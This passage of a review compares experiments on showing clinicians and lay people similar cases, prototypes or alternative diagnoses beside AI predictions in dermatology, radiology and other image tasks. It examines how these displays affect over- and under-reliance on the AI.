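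This is a concern for medical displays because the physician's own reading is supposed to be a check on the AI. The result makes it more plausible that showing a physician three melanomas could change how they see a harmless mole. Recording the physician's diagnosis before showing any cases would at least preserve the first reading.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the 2022 comparison of shown and hidden boxes. The closest recent experiment on similar images is in Ford and Keane's *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025). They asked 98 lay participants to judge a classifier's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was meant to be unfamiliar to them. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. Everyone saw three training images of the predicted digit. One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the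 other saw images chosen as typical of that digit.

People were better at rejecting wrong labels when they saw typical examples than when they saw nearest neighbours. On a five-point scale of how correct each label seemed, they gave wrong labels an average of 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours. Both groups rated right labels almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). People with typical examples also judged more labels correctly (70% against 65%) and took about three seconds less per image. Reported trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so people can get better at catching errors without reporting a change in trust.

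This is probably because a nearest neighbour is chosen to resemble the query image, even when the label is wrong. If a classifier misreads a badly written 4 as a 7, the nearest 7s will probably be odd ones that look like a 4, while a typical 7 makes the mistake obvious. Similarly, a physician might spot a nevus mislabelled as melanoma more easily beside a typical melanoma than beside the most nevus-like melanomas in the library. But melanomas vary much more than printed or neatly written digits, and an unusual melanoma might look mislabelled beside typical ones. The experiment also had no group without examples, so it can't show whether either kind of example was better than none.

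Two studies from 2026 tested whether people could predict a model's behaviour. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people had to anticipate the actions of a simulated driver. One group saw prototypes and the other saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures but did not increase their overall confidence.

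*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested several explanations of bird classifiers with 33 people. With a new model that computes each part's contribution from that part alone, participants predicted the model's decision 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for an older prototype model and 38.4% for Grad-CAM. They chose the true species from four options 43.4%, 39.4% and 40.4% of the time, respectively. The only significant difference was between the new model and a fourth method, which did worst on both tasks. This was a pilot study. The small differences in how often people identified the species suggest that understanding a model better may do little to help them find the right answer.

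In their review, Raees and Papangelis list example-based explanations among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. The 22 experiments they reviewed cover many kinds of task, not just images, and 20 used lay participants.

### From birds to patients

Half the labels in the bird experiment were wrong, and a hospital would not knowingly use a classifier that bad. The acceptance and rejection rates are more useful to a hospital than the combined score, but they may also be different there. A physician who sees a wrong label one time in 20 may check less carefully than someone who sees one half the time, or may have learned from experience which labels to doubt. Participants in the 2021 experiment got no feedback during the test, so they had little chance to learn this.

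Lay participants also know less than clinicians about what they are comparing. Most can't name a flycatcher without help, so they depend on the photographs provided. A dermatologist looking at a mole can form an independent opinion and may notice that two ragged borders differ in an important way. The boxes helped on unfamiliar birds but not on everyday objects, so they might help a primary care physician more than a dermatologist. This is only a guess, because the two tests also differed in the images, the errors and the number of look-alike classes.

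The features that identify a bird species are usually visible in a photograph, whereas a mole may need a biopsy and a faint shadow on an X-ray may need a second scan. Physicians also know the patient's age and history, and can order a test instead of accepting or rejecting the label. A participant who wrongly accepts "Western gull" loses nothing, while a physician who wrongly accepts "nevus" (a benign mole) may send a patient home with cancer. Fear of that outcome could make physicians reject more labels than lay participants do, whether or not they are shown similar cases.

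## Clinicians shown similar whole cases

Similar cases might affect physicians differently than they affected the lay participants in the bird and dog experiments. Xu and colleagues tested this in the most detail. They showed the prediction alone, a saliency map, similar images or generated text to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. The detailed figures come from the December 2025 preprint, which includes full statistical tables. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's announcement of the published article, Xu reports that lay people shown text explanations gained about 13% when the AI was right and lost about 21% when it was wrong. Both figures match the preprint.

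### What each group had to do

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one display and one of two orders. Everyone judged each of 12 photographs twice. In the human-first order, participants made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. In the AI-first order, they saw the output beside the photograph from the start, then reconsidered with the output hidden. Only the human-first participants gave unaided answers, so only their results can show how much the AI changed a diagnosis.

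Lay people classified photographs as melanoma or nevus after a short tutorial. The classifier was right on ten of each person's twelve photographs, an accuracy of 83%, which is close to what it normally achieved.

The physicians and medical students had a much harder task. They typed their top three diagnoses for each photograph, using an autocomplete list of 445 skin diseases. Ten of the 12 photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The other two each showed one of 30 other conditions.

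The researchers chose the photographs shown to physicians so that the AI would be right on about 79% of them. The AI's balanced accuracy for the four main conditions was 47.8% on its full test set, so it looked far better to the physicians than it actually was.

### Lay people followed right and wrong labels

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. They would have scored 83.3% by accepting every label the AI gave. Almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms on nevi, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. The AI did little to prevent missed cancers, since accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

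The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Generated text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the bare prediction, similar images added 2.3 points to the gain from right labels and 2.4 points to the loss from wrong ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The pattern looks like the dog-breed result, in which nearest neighbours made people accept more labels of both kinds. The overall advantage of similar images was 1.5 points, which was also not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 points worse to 5.0 points better. Only the generated text differed significantly from the bare prediction in how much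 its effect depended on the AI being right.

By these figures, using the AI is better than not using it if its accuracy is above about 61% when clinicians see similar images, or about 63% when they see only the prediction. The classifier in the experiment was well above both thresholds.

### Good matches helped no more than poor ones

If people use similar images to check a label, close and relevant images should help them more than poor ones. Xu and colleagues asked three dermatologists to rate how correct and informative each explanation was, and divided the explanations into high and low quality.

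The quality of the similar images made no significant difference. When the AI was right, lay people gained 3.9 points more with low-quality sets than with high-quality ones. For physicians, the difference between low and high quality was 0.8 points. The dermatologists who rated the images agreed only moderately, so their ratings may have missed real differences in quality. Still, the result is consistent with people mostly following the label and paying little attention to how well the images matched.

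Poor explanations were more persuasive as text than as images. When the AI was right, lay people shown a poor explanation gained about 9 points more with text than with similar images, a significant difference. Text can give a reason that sounds complete, whereas people looking at three photographs have to work out the reason themselves.

Partly for this reason, Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public might use similar images, which they expect to encourage users to compare actively instead of accepting the AI's answer passively. Their results support this only weakly. When the AI was wrong, similar images did less harm than text but more harm than the saliency map or the bare prediction, and none of these differences was significant in direct comparisons between the displays.

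### Physicians ignored many right labels

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their top three included the right one 16.1% of the time. They might do better in a clinic, where they could examine the patient and ask how long the rash had been there. The researchers had also chosen conditions that physicians diagnose less accurately on dark skin.

The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points, to about 33% and 60%, but a physician who always typed the AI's label first would have been right about 79% of the time. Many physicians probably listed the AI's label below a diagnosis of their own. Their main error was relying too little on the AI. That might be sensible with a classifier as weak as this one normally was, but it left them much less accurate than the AI on the photographs they saw.

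The table shows the physicians' gains, in percentage points.

| Display | First diagnosis | Any of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Saliency map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Generated text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true for their first diagnosis but not for their top three, where they did best with the saliency map. For the first diagnosis, no explanation differed significantly from the prediction alone. The data are compatible with similar images being anywhere from 18 points worse than the prediction alone to 8 points better. The study had only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order, too few to detect a modest effect.

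Similar images did not make the physicians significantly more confident either. Their confidence rose by 2.4 points with similar images and 1.8 points with the prediction alone.

### Why wrong labels seemed to do physicians no harm

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors by relying on their own expertise. A simpler explanation is that they got almost none of these cases right to begin with, so their accuracy could hardly fall.

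Over-reliance lowers accuracy only when a physician gives up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. About 76 physicians were in the human-first order, and each saw about 2.5 photographs with a wrong label, for a total of about 190 readings. If they were initially right on 11.5% of those, a wrong label could have led a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis in only about 22 readings in the experiment, or five or six for each display. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would also have been following the AI's error, but that switch would not change accuracy.

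The comparison with lay people is inconclusive because the two groups did different tasks. The medical students are a better comparison. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they got photographs right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

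However, this measure counts some people as deferential because they lack skill. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time and never looks at the AI will get both of two wrongly labelled photographs wrong 78% of the time, so they will usually look deferential. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. Less skilled people may well rely on AI more, but counting how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one would be a better test.

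The physicians' details may also be unreliable. The researchers recruited participants through hospital networks and online medical platforms, and the statistical tables include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant's details must be wrong.

### What happened when the AI went first

Seeing the AI first made no significant difference to final accuracy. Accuracy in the human-first order was 0.5 points higher for lay people and 2.0 points lower for physicians. The confidence interval for physicians ran from 9 points lower to 5 points higher, so the order could still matter for them.

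Hiding the AI's output and asking people to think again also changed accuracy very little, with second-round gains of 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 points for physicians. Both groups had already seen the label and could presumably remember it.

The concern about showing the AI first is based on the share of participants who were deferential. Among people shown similar images, that share was 9.8 percentage points higher for lay people and 9.0 points higher for physicians when the AI came first. The largest increase for physicians was with generated text, at 19.0 points before adjustment for other characteristics and 12.1 points after. None of these increases was significant.

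Columbia DBMI's publicity for the study describes the effect more firmly, saying that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The preprint's abstract goes further, stating that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The results in the tables suggest this but do not establish it.

Even so, asking for the physician's diagnosis first is a reasonable precaution, since doing so did not clearly reduce accuracy in the experiment. Xu and colleagues also propose showing the similar cases only when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. They did not test this, but it would save time on routine cases and show the images when they might help a clinician decide whether to change the diagnosis.

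### Dermatologists who got similar images instead of a label

The idea that similar images would help dermatologists is older than these experiments. Tschandl (2018) compared using the same kind of network to predict a diagnosis directly and to retrieve similar images. The images were dermatoscopic (close-up photographs taken through a magnifying instrument pressed against the skin). Retrieval was about as accurate as direct prediction.

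Retrieval did better than classification when the network had learned only three diagnoses but the test images covered eight. In one comparison, average precision doubled from 0.184 to 0.368. A retrieval library can contain examples of the five diagnoses that a three-label classifier cannot name. Tschandl concluded that retrieval might help clinicians more than a classifier's probabilities would, though no clinicians took part in the study.

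Two years later, a large reader study found the opposite. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and Rinner recruited 302 readers from 41 countries. They included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The readers sorted pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

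- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI retrieved
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing readers the AI's seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but showing them similar images did not improve it. The images also took longer to use, averaging 16.5 seconds compared with 4.6 seconds for the probabilities. Readers could enlarge the retrieved images to inspect them, but did so less often as the test went on.

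The dermatology readers got similar images instead of a prediction and had to infer the diagnosis themselves, whereas the physicians and lay people in Xu and colleagues' later study got a prediction with similar images below it. The 2020 result is good evidence that a plain list of probabilities is easier to use than a set of images, but the study didn't test whether the images would have helped readers who already had the probabilities.

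Tschandl and Rinner also tested the effect of wrong AI output, but only when it was shown as probabilities. In cases where the AI had been right, they altered the output to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and readers at every level of experience did worse, including experts. These readers were right most of the time when working alone, so their accuracy had much further to fall than that of the physicians in the later study.

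### A small study with a large gain

Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, found a much better result for similar images. Eight residents and one expert with more than 25 years of experience, all at the University Hospital Zurich, each diagnosed 100 dermatoscopic images in the same seven categories. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six closest images from the library and the diagnoses of those six.

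Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. Readers mistook 53% fewer other lesions for melanoma, which in a clinic would mean fewer needless operations. Saliency maps focused the retrieval network on the relevant parts of the image during training, but the readers didn't see the maps.

The readers may have relied mainly on the diagnoses printed with the images. The closest image's diagnosis was correct 84% of the time, averaged across the seven categories, and 95% of the time for nevi, which made up about two-thirds of the dataset. Someone who only copied that diagnosis would probably have done at least as well as the readers. The researchers would have needed another group that saw only the diagnoses to find out whether the pictures helped.

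The design also leaves other explanations open. Everyone worked first without help and then with it, so practice could account for some of the gain, although a day's practice is unlikely to add 22 points. The readers were volunteers from the clinic where the study took place and may have studied the retrieved images more carefully than the 302 online readers did. Comparing six images with clearly marked diagnoses also probably took less effort.

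### 2-Factor Retrieval for chest X-rays

The studies above retrieved images because they resembled the patient's. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, instead showed physicians four standard examples of the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI predicted a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the physician saw four X-rays in which other physicians had confirmed one. The two "factors" are that the AI must retrieve the right examples and that the physician must recognise the same disease in the patient's X-ray.

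The participants were 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from internal medicine, anaesthesiology, surgery and emergency medicine. Each read 12 chest X-rays showing a mass or nodule, an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax or fluid around the lung, and chose from 14 possible diagnoses. They read three with no AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional saliency map, and three with the diagnosis and the four examples. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

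The last column combines the reported results in those proportions.

| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis itself, which raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was right. The examples added another 5 points. Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples outperformed the other displays, but the confidence intervals for the diagnosis with examples (57% to 81%) and without them (51% to 76%) largely overlap.

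Readers were right on only about a quarter of the X-rays that the AI got wrong, but the group without AI did no better on them. Wrong labels therefore didn't lower accuracy on average, and the four examples didn't help readers catch them. Because these X-rays were hard even without AI, wrong labels couldn't have lowered accuracy much, as with the dermatology photographs.

Radiologists seemed to gain the most from the examples. When the AI was right, their accuracy was about 65% with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the saliency map. However, with 25 radiologists reading three X-rays each, the AI was right in only about 50 readings per display, so the advantage over the diagnosis alone is two or three answers.

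When physicians had little confidence in their answer, they were also most accurate with examples, at about 30%, compared with about 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the saliency map. This would be useful if it held up in a larger study, since unsure physicians are the most likely to look at the examples. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display could have affected which answers counted as unsure.

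### Bayesian Teaching and examples of the AI's mistakes

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, chose examples to teach the reader how the AI behaves. Their AI looked for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. For each patient, the software selected four earlier X-rays: one in which the AI had correctly found a pneumothorax, one in which it had correctly found none, one false alarm and one miss. Readers could see that the AI makes mistakes and what some of them look like, which they would not learn from a display that shows only cases with the predicted label.

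The selection method, Bayesian Teaching, treats the explanation as a lesson. Let *D* be a set of four examples and Θ the AI's answer for the patient. The probability of choosing *D* is

$$P_T(D \mid \Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta \mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

Here *P<sub>T</sub>*(*D*) gives an equal chance to every set of four examples, one of each kind. *P<sub>L</sub>*(Θ | *D*) is the probability that a learner shown only those four examples would give the AI's answer for this patient. The learner is a copy of the AI's final stage, which has four adjustable numbers and turns a map of suspicious pixels into a yes or no. The software tried 10,000 random sets and picked one that made the learner almost certain to give the AI's answer. The chosen X-rays therefore don't have to look like the patient's.

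Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. In one part of the experiment, they saw the four examples and a saliency map of the patient's X-ray, then predicted the AI's answer. They were right on six of eight X-rays on average. Diagnosing every X-ray correctly would have matched the AI on only four, because the AI was wrong on the other four. But the saliency map showed the pixel probabilities the AI used to compute its answer, so it may have revealed that answer. Nobody made predictions without the examples.

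The other part did test the examples separately. Participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to "certify" the AI for X-rays like this one. They made half of these decisions with a saliency map alone and half with the map and the four examples. Overall, they certified the AI in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Adding the examples made no reliable difference.

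Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong answer, they gave their agreement as a reason. An explanation can't do much to correct a mistake that the reader and the AI share unless it makes the reader look again at the patient's X-ray. The study found no evidence of a benefit, though with eight participants it could have missed one.

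### Why the results differ

The table compares the effect of the cases in each study. "Baseline" is the readers' accuracy without AI.

| Readers | Baseline | AI accuracy in the test | Cases compared with | Effect of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302, mostly dermatologists (Tschandl and Rinner) | 63.6% | About 80% | No help | No improvement |
| 9 dermatology readers (Gassner and colleagues) | 62% | 84% for the closest image | No help, a day earlier | +22 points |
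| 8 radiology trainees (Folke and colleagues) | Not given as a percentage | 50% | Saliency map | No reliable difference |
| 69 physicians (Solomon and colleagues) | 38% | 67% | Diagnosis alone | About +3 points, within chance |
| 153 primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% | About 79% | Diagnosis and confidence score | −4.9 points, not significant |
| 623 lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 69.7% | 83% | Diagnosis and confidence score | +1.5 points, not significant |

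Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what they compared the cases with. Only the Zurich study found a large gain, and its readers could learn the AI's diagnosis only from the retrieved images. When readers already had the AI's diagnosis, adding cases never made a clear difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from the diagnosis, whether it appears as a label or on the retrieved images.

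The dermatologists in the 2020 study are an exception, because they had images with known diagnoses and still gained nothing. They took a long time and quickly lost interest, so they may have found it too much trouble to work out an answer from the pictures. A hospital should therefore test the exact layout it plans to use, as well as the retrieval method behind it.

The studies also differed in how accurate the AI was. When a classifier is right 79% of the time, a physician who rejects many correct labels can gain more by accepting more labels than by catching more errors. In the Bayesian Teaching experiment, where half the AI's answers were wrong, accepting more of them would have brought no such benefit. In both studies that added cases to a diagnosis, physicians were less accurate than the AI alone with every display, so they needed more than better error detection.

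The effect of expertise is harder to isolate because the less expert groups usually did easier tasks. The best comparison within a single task comes from the medical students, and it suggests that knowing more about skin disease makes people less likely to follow a wrong label. But the 2020 study found that wrong probabilities misled experts too. The two findings are compatible if expertise reduces the risk without removing it, and if the primary care physicians seemed less easily misled than they were because they started with so few right answers.

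A fairer test of whether similar cases mislead physicians would use a task they can often do correctly unaided. If the primary care physicians had started at the dermatology readers' accuracy of 63.6%, about 120 of the 190 readings with wrong labels would have started with a correct diagnosis that the AI could overturn, instead of 22.

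## Showing cases for more than one diagnosis

In most of the displays described so far, every case has the label the AI predicted, so the cases appear to support its prediction even when it is wrong. If the classifier calls a nevus a melanoma, the display leaves out any nevi that look more like the lesion than the melanomas it shows, as it did with the eight nevi in the earlier vote. *DoubleTake* (2026), a paper on medical image reasoning, argues that retrieving only the most similar images is poorly suited to choosing between diagnoses, because that choice needs varied evidence as much as relevant evidence.

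A measure called weight of evidence makes the problem more precise. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use it to describe how far a feature *x* supports a diagnosis *h*:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 30% of melanomas have a border as ragged as that of the patient's lesion. If 10% of nevi do too, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the border supports melanoma. If 30% of nevi do, the ratio is 1 and the border is no evidence either way. A physician who is shown only three ragged melanomas can't tell which situation applies. Adding a few nevi wouldn't reveal the percentages, but it could show that some nevi have ragged borders too.

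Researchers have tried three ways of adding the missing cases. The table applies them to the mole.

| Display | What the physician sees | Is the AI's label shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for each diagnosis, without a recommendation | The nearest melanomas and the nearest nevi | No |
| One neighbour from each likely diagnosis | The nearest melanoma, the nearest nevus and the nearest example of each other likely condition | Yes |
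| Nearest case with a different label | The nearest melanoma and the nearest case of anything else | Yes |

### Orthopaedists who saw cases instead of a recommendation

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 10 spine specialists and six orthopaedic residents to look for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays, some of them complex. The physicians first decided alone whether each X-ray showed a fracture and rated their confidence. Software then showed them three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two were the closest matches that shared the physician's diagnosis, and the third was the closest match with the opposite diagnosis. The software offered no diagnosis or probability of its own. The physicians then gave a final answer.

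Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not a significant change. The physicians changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. With the cases, the physicians made six fewer errors overall. The reported rates imply five fewer false alarms and only one fewer missed fracture, which Cabitza and colleagues consider the much more serious mistake.

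The specialists and the residents responded differently. The numbers of changed answers below follow from the rates in the study.

| Readers | Accuracy alone | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 76% | 10 | 2 |
| 6 residents | 83% | 1 | 3 |

Working alone, the residents did better than the specialists, perhaps because they took the task more seriously and spent about 15% longer on it. None of the residents became more accurate with the cases, yet they rated the cases as more useful than the specialists did. So few answers changed that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which sixteen clinicians read 18 difficult spine X-rays with heatmaps for the two opposing diagnoses instead of similar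 cases. Experienced readers became significantly more accurate on complex X-rays, while less experienced readers benefited less, possibly because the display demanded too much mental effort. If that holds for similar cases, these displays may help less experienced readers least, such as a primary care physician assessing a mole.

In the 2024 study, the physicians' average confidence rose slightly, but not significantly. When their confidence in an answer changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Higher confidence isn't clearly a benefit, since 50 answers were wrong both before and after the physicians saw the cases. Two of the three cases always agreed with the physician's first answer, so the display favoured the physician's opinion, just as showing only cases with the predicted label favours the AI's. Showing equal numbers of cases for each diagnosis would be fairer.

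The retrieved cases could also mislead. One X-ray was of a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, but the most similar cases had no fracture. Another X-ray had no fracture, but the most similar case had one.

### Why the researchers wanted to add effort

Cabitza and colleagues call their approach "frictional AI", a design that deliberately makes the user do some of the thinking. They worry that physicians who receive a ready-made answer will follow it too easily and gradually lose their diagnostic skill. They also suggest physicians may defer to a machine to protect themselves against accusations of malpractice. Comparing cases should move physicians from a quick, intuitive judgement towards a slower, more analytical one.

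The researchers acknowledge that their concern about dependence and lost skill still needs strong evidence. Their experiment couldn't provide it, because no group saw an AI recommendation and nobody tracked the physicians' skills over time. Some support comes from outside medical imaging. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which explanations comparing the AI's answer with an alternative improved independent decision-making more than one-sided explanations did, with no loss of accuracy.

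Le and colleagues directly tested the effect of leaving out the recommendation, though with house prices instead of images. They asked 302 lay participants to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The AI was wrong for half of the 12 houses.

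People who saw no recommendation chose the AI's wrong answer 53.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the group that saw its prediction. They also chose a different answer from the AI more often when it was right, 24.4% of the time compared with 17.8%. Both groups took about 18 minutes. Misleading evidence was still a problem. For one house, it strongly supported the wrong price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose that price.

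*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same idea to skin cancer. The user picks one of seven diagnoses, and the software shows the evidence for and against it.

### Balanced cases still have to look similar to people

When the AI gives no recommendation, the reader depends heavily on the choice of cases. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed lay participants a chest X-ray beside one normal X-ray and one with pneumonia, and asked which diagnosis was right without showing them the AI's prediction. About 30 people tested each way of choosing the two comparison cases.

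| How the software chose the two cases | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from each diagnosis | 65.9% |
| Nearest of each diagnosis, ordinary embedding | 63.8% |
| Nearest of each diagnosis, human-aligned embedding | 79.1% |
| Nearest with the predicted label and furthest with the other, human-aligned embedding | 90.0% |

The nearest cases from the ordinary embedding were no more useful than random ones, even though the classifier behind that embedding was 97.3% accurate. The classifier could separate the two diagnoses well without giving similar embeddings to X-rays that look alike to people.

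To create the human-aligned embedding, the researchers collected 2,000 judgements from 100 online workers, who each time chose which of two X-rays looked more like a third. Training then pursued two goals at once, predicting the right diagnosis and matching these judgements. For a reference image *r*, the chosen image *a* and the rejected image *b*, the second goal added the penalty

$$\max\big(d(r,a) - d(r,b) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

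where *d* is the distance between embeddings. The penalty disappears once the chosen image is closer to the reference than the rejected one by at least 1.

The display in the last row of the table also contains one case of each diagnosis, but the choice of cases steers people towards the AI's hidden prediction. This worked well here because the prediction was nearly always right. When the prediction is wrong, it steers people towards the error, and Liu and colleagues advise against using it in practice. A hospital would therefore need to check how a two-sided display selects its cases.

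Participants who saw the fairly chosen cases without the classifier's label were right 79.1% of the time. If they had seen the label and copied it, they would have been right about 97% of the time. Readers who can't interpret the images themselves may lose more from not seeing the label than they gain from balanced cases.

### One bird from each of five species

The display tested in *PCNN*, short for "probable-class nearest neighbors", shows the AI's label along with the nearest training image from each of the five species the classifier ranks as most likely. 27 lay volunteers saw this display, and another 33 saw the five nearest images from the predicted species alone. Each person accepted or rejected 30 labels, drawn from a pool of 300 right and 300 wrong ones.

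| Display | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five images of the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One image from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw several species rejected more than twice as many wrong labels as people who saw only one. People who saw only Caspian terns, for example, tended to accept the label "Caspian tern" because they didn't know that other terns look almost the same.

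Some of the improvement came from greater suspicion, since people also rejected more correct labels. But *d*′, which measures how well people tell correct labels from wrong ones, rose from 0.58 to 0.82, whereas boxes around matching regions did not raise it. The calculation is again rough, but it suggests that the alternatives gave people useful information as well as making them more suspicious.

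The alternatives could also help people find the right answer, though this experiment didn't test that. The original classifier ranked the true species first for 85.9% of the test images and among its top five for 97.5%, so for about four in five of its errors, the right species was one of its next four guesses. In the same way, a physician who rejects "melanoma" could find the correct diagnosis among the other cases on the screen.

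The software also used such neighbours to improve its own predictions. A second network compared the query with the nearest image from each of the ten most likely species and estimated how likely the two were to show the same species. Multiplying these estimates by the classifier's confidence scores raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The neighbours helped determine the final label, but they don't explain how the classifier produced its original ranking.

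### The nearest case with a different label

A simpler option is to add a single case, the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the case most similar to the query among those with a different label. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson expected this neighbour to help people judge how far a similar case applies, but were surprised by the result.

Their 89 participants saw predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The predictions came from written records, not images, and used facts such as the amount drunk and the length of the visit. Each participant rated explanations for 12 predictions on a five-point scale. Some explanations showed only the most similar earlier drinker. Others also included either a comparison of the two people, in a table or text, or the most similar drinker with the opposite result.

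Adding the opposite case to the nearest one lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by roughly 0.3 points. But about half the predictions were wrong, so less trust may have been the right response. Gates and colleagues measured opinions of the explanations, not decisions, so we can't tell whether the opposite case would have helped people catch errors. The result is compatible with the bird experiment, where people caught more errors because they found the AI's labels less convincing.

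Gates and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues, which included hospital admission decisions for patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The nearest unlike case had little effect overall, but people found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts might use such cases more in a harder domain than drinking and driving.

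### What it costs to catch more errors

Half the labels in the bird experiment were wrong, but the improved classifier is normally right 88.6% of the time. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates in normal use, the results for 1,000 labels would be as follows.

| | Predicted species only | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected, out of 114 | 25 | 56 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 886 | 80 | 179 |
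| Correct judgements | 83% | 76% |

Showing five species would catch 31 more errors but lead people to reject 99 more correct labels. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Accepting every label would give the most correct judgements, 88.6%, but catch no errors.

For a mole, the balance depends on the label. Most people would probably consider a missed melanoma over three times as bad as a needless biopsy, so the nearest melanomas seem worth showing when the AI labels the mole a nevus. This threshold of three would be higher if the classifier's "nevus" labels were wrong less often than the bird labels. If the AI labels the mole a melanoma, a physician who rejects a correct label could send a patient home with cancer. Showing similar-looking nevi might then do more harm than good, unless the physician treats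 any remaining doubt as a reason for a biopsy.

It is less clear how much time the extra cases would add. Cabitza and colleagues didn't measure this. The house-price experiment found no delay, but it used a chart of evidence, which may be quicker to read than X-rays are to compare. Similar images slowed the dermatology readers in the 2020 study, and cases from several diagnoses would give them more to compare.

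Showing alternatives only when the classifier gives them a reasonable probability could save time. *PCNN* tried something similar inside its software by ignoring every species to which the classifier gave less than a 1% chance. This cut the average number of comparisons from ten to about 2.5 and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. A display with the same cut-off would usually show two or three species instead of five, and would show no alternatives when the classifier's confidence was close to 100%. The physician would then get no warning about confident errors, which a confidence score can't reveal either.

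## Clinicians shown matched regions or prototypes

In the bird experiment, boxes around matching regions led lay participants to reject more labels, both correct and incorrect. Nicolson and colleagues ran the closest test with clinicians, using a version of ProtoPNet to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head.

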